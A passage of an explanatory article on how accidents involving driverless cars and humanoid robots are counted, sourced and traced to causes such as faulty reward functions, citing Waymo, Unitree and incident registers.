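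California barred the same company's driverless cars from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The two findings are compatible because a car can crash rarely on average and still handle an unusual scene badly, and injury counts don't include near misses. Neither finding isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether faulty driving rewards like those in the academic audit affect cars on the road.

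Nobody has published comparable figures for humanoids. China Newsweek cites an estimate that China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would exceed 10 billion in 2026. If rental hours also grew tenfold and accidents tripled, news reports would give the impression of growing danger even though accidents per hour had fallen by 70%. We have neither the hours nor a full count of accidents, so we can't tell whether the robots are becoming safer.

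The count depends on which accidents attract attention. The girl in Xiangyang lost her teeth in November 2025, but her case drew wide coverage only in late August 2026, after the Urumqi video had spread worldwide. A list compiled in the spring would probably have missed it. Incident registers can have the same bias. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, concerns a widely shared clip that Elon Musk had commented on. The robot was copying human movements when it kicked an engineer. The monitor's AI-generated summary presents this as a malfunction, but the robot may have copied the kick correctly.

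Several reports of an accident may also come from a single source. Futurism and NDTV both rely on *Shanghai Daily* for the boy's condition after the Urumqi kick, and Prada takes the robot's weight from Futurism. The Machine Record requires two independent websites for cases based on news, but two websites can repeat the same newspaper.

Accident records are weakest on causes, because companies rarely publish what their robots' software was doing at the time. Outsiders sometimes learn of a company's internal concerns only through lawsuits. For example, Futurism reports that a former Figure engineer alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull.

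With the right records, engineers could often identify the cause. They would first check whether an operator had sent the command. If not, they could recreate the situation in the training simulator and run the same policy. If the simulated robot also ran into the wall and still earned a high return, the reward would be the likely cause. If it braked in time, they would look for a difference between the simulator and the real machine, such as a slippery track or a weak motor. This requires the command log, the policy and the reward function, and no one has published all three for any of the five humanoid incidents in the table.
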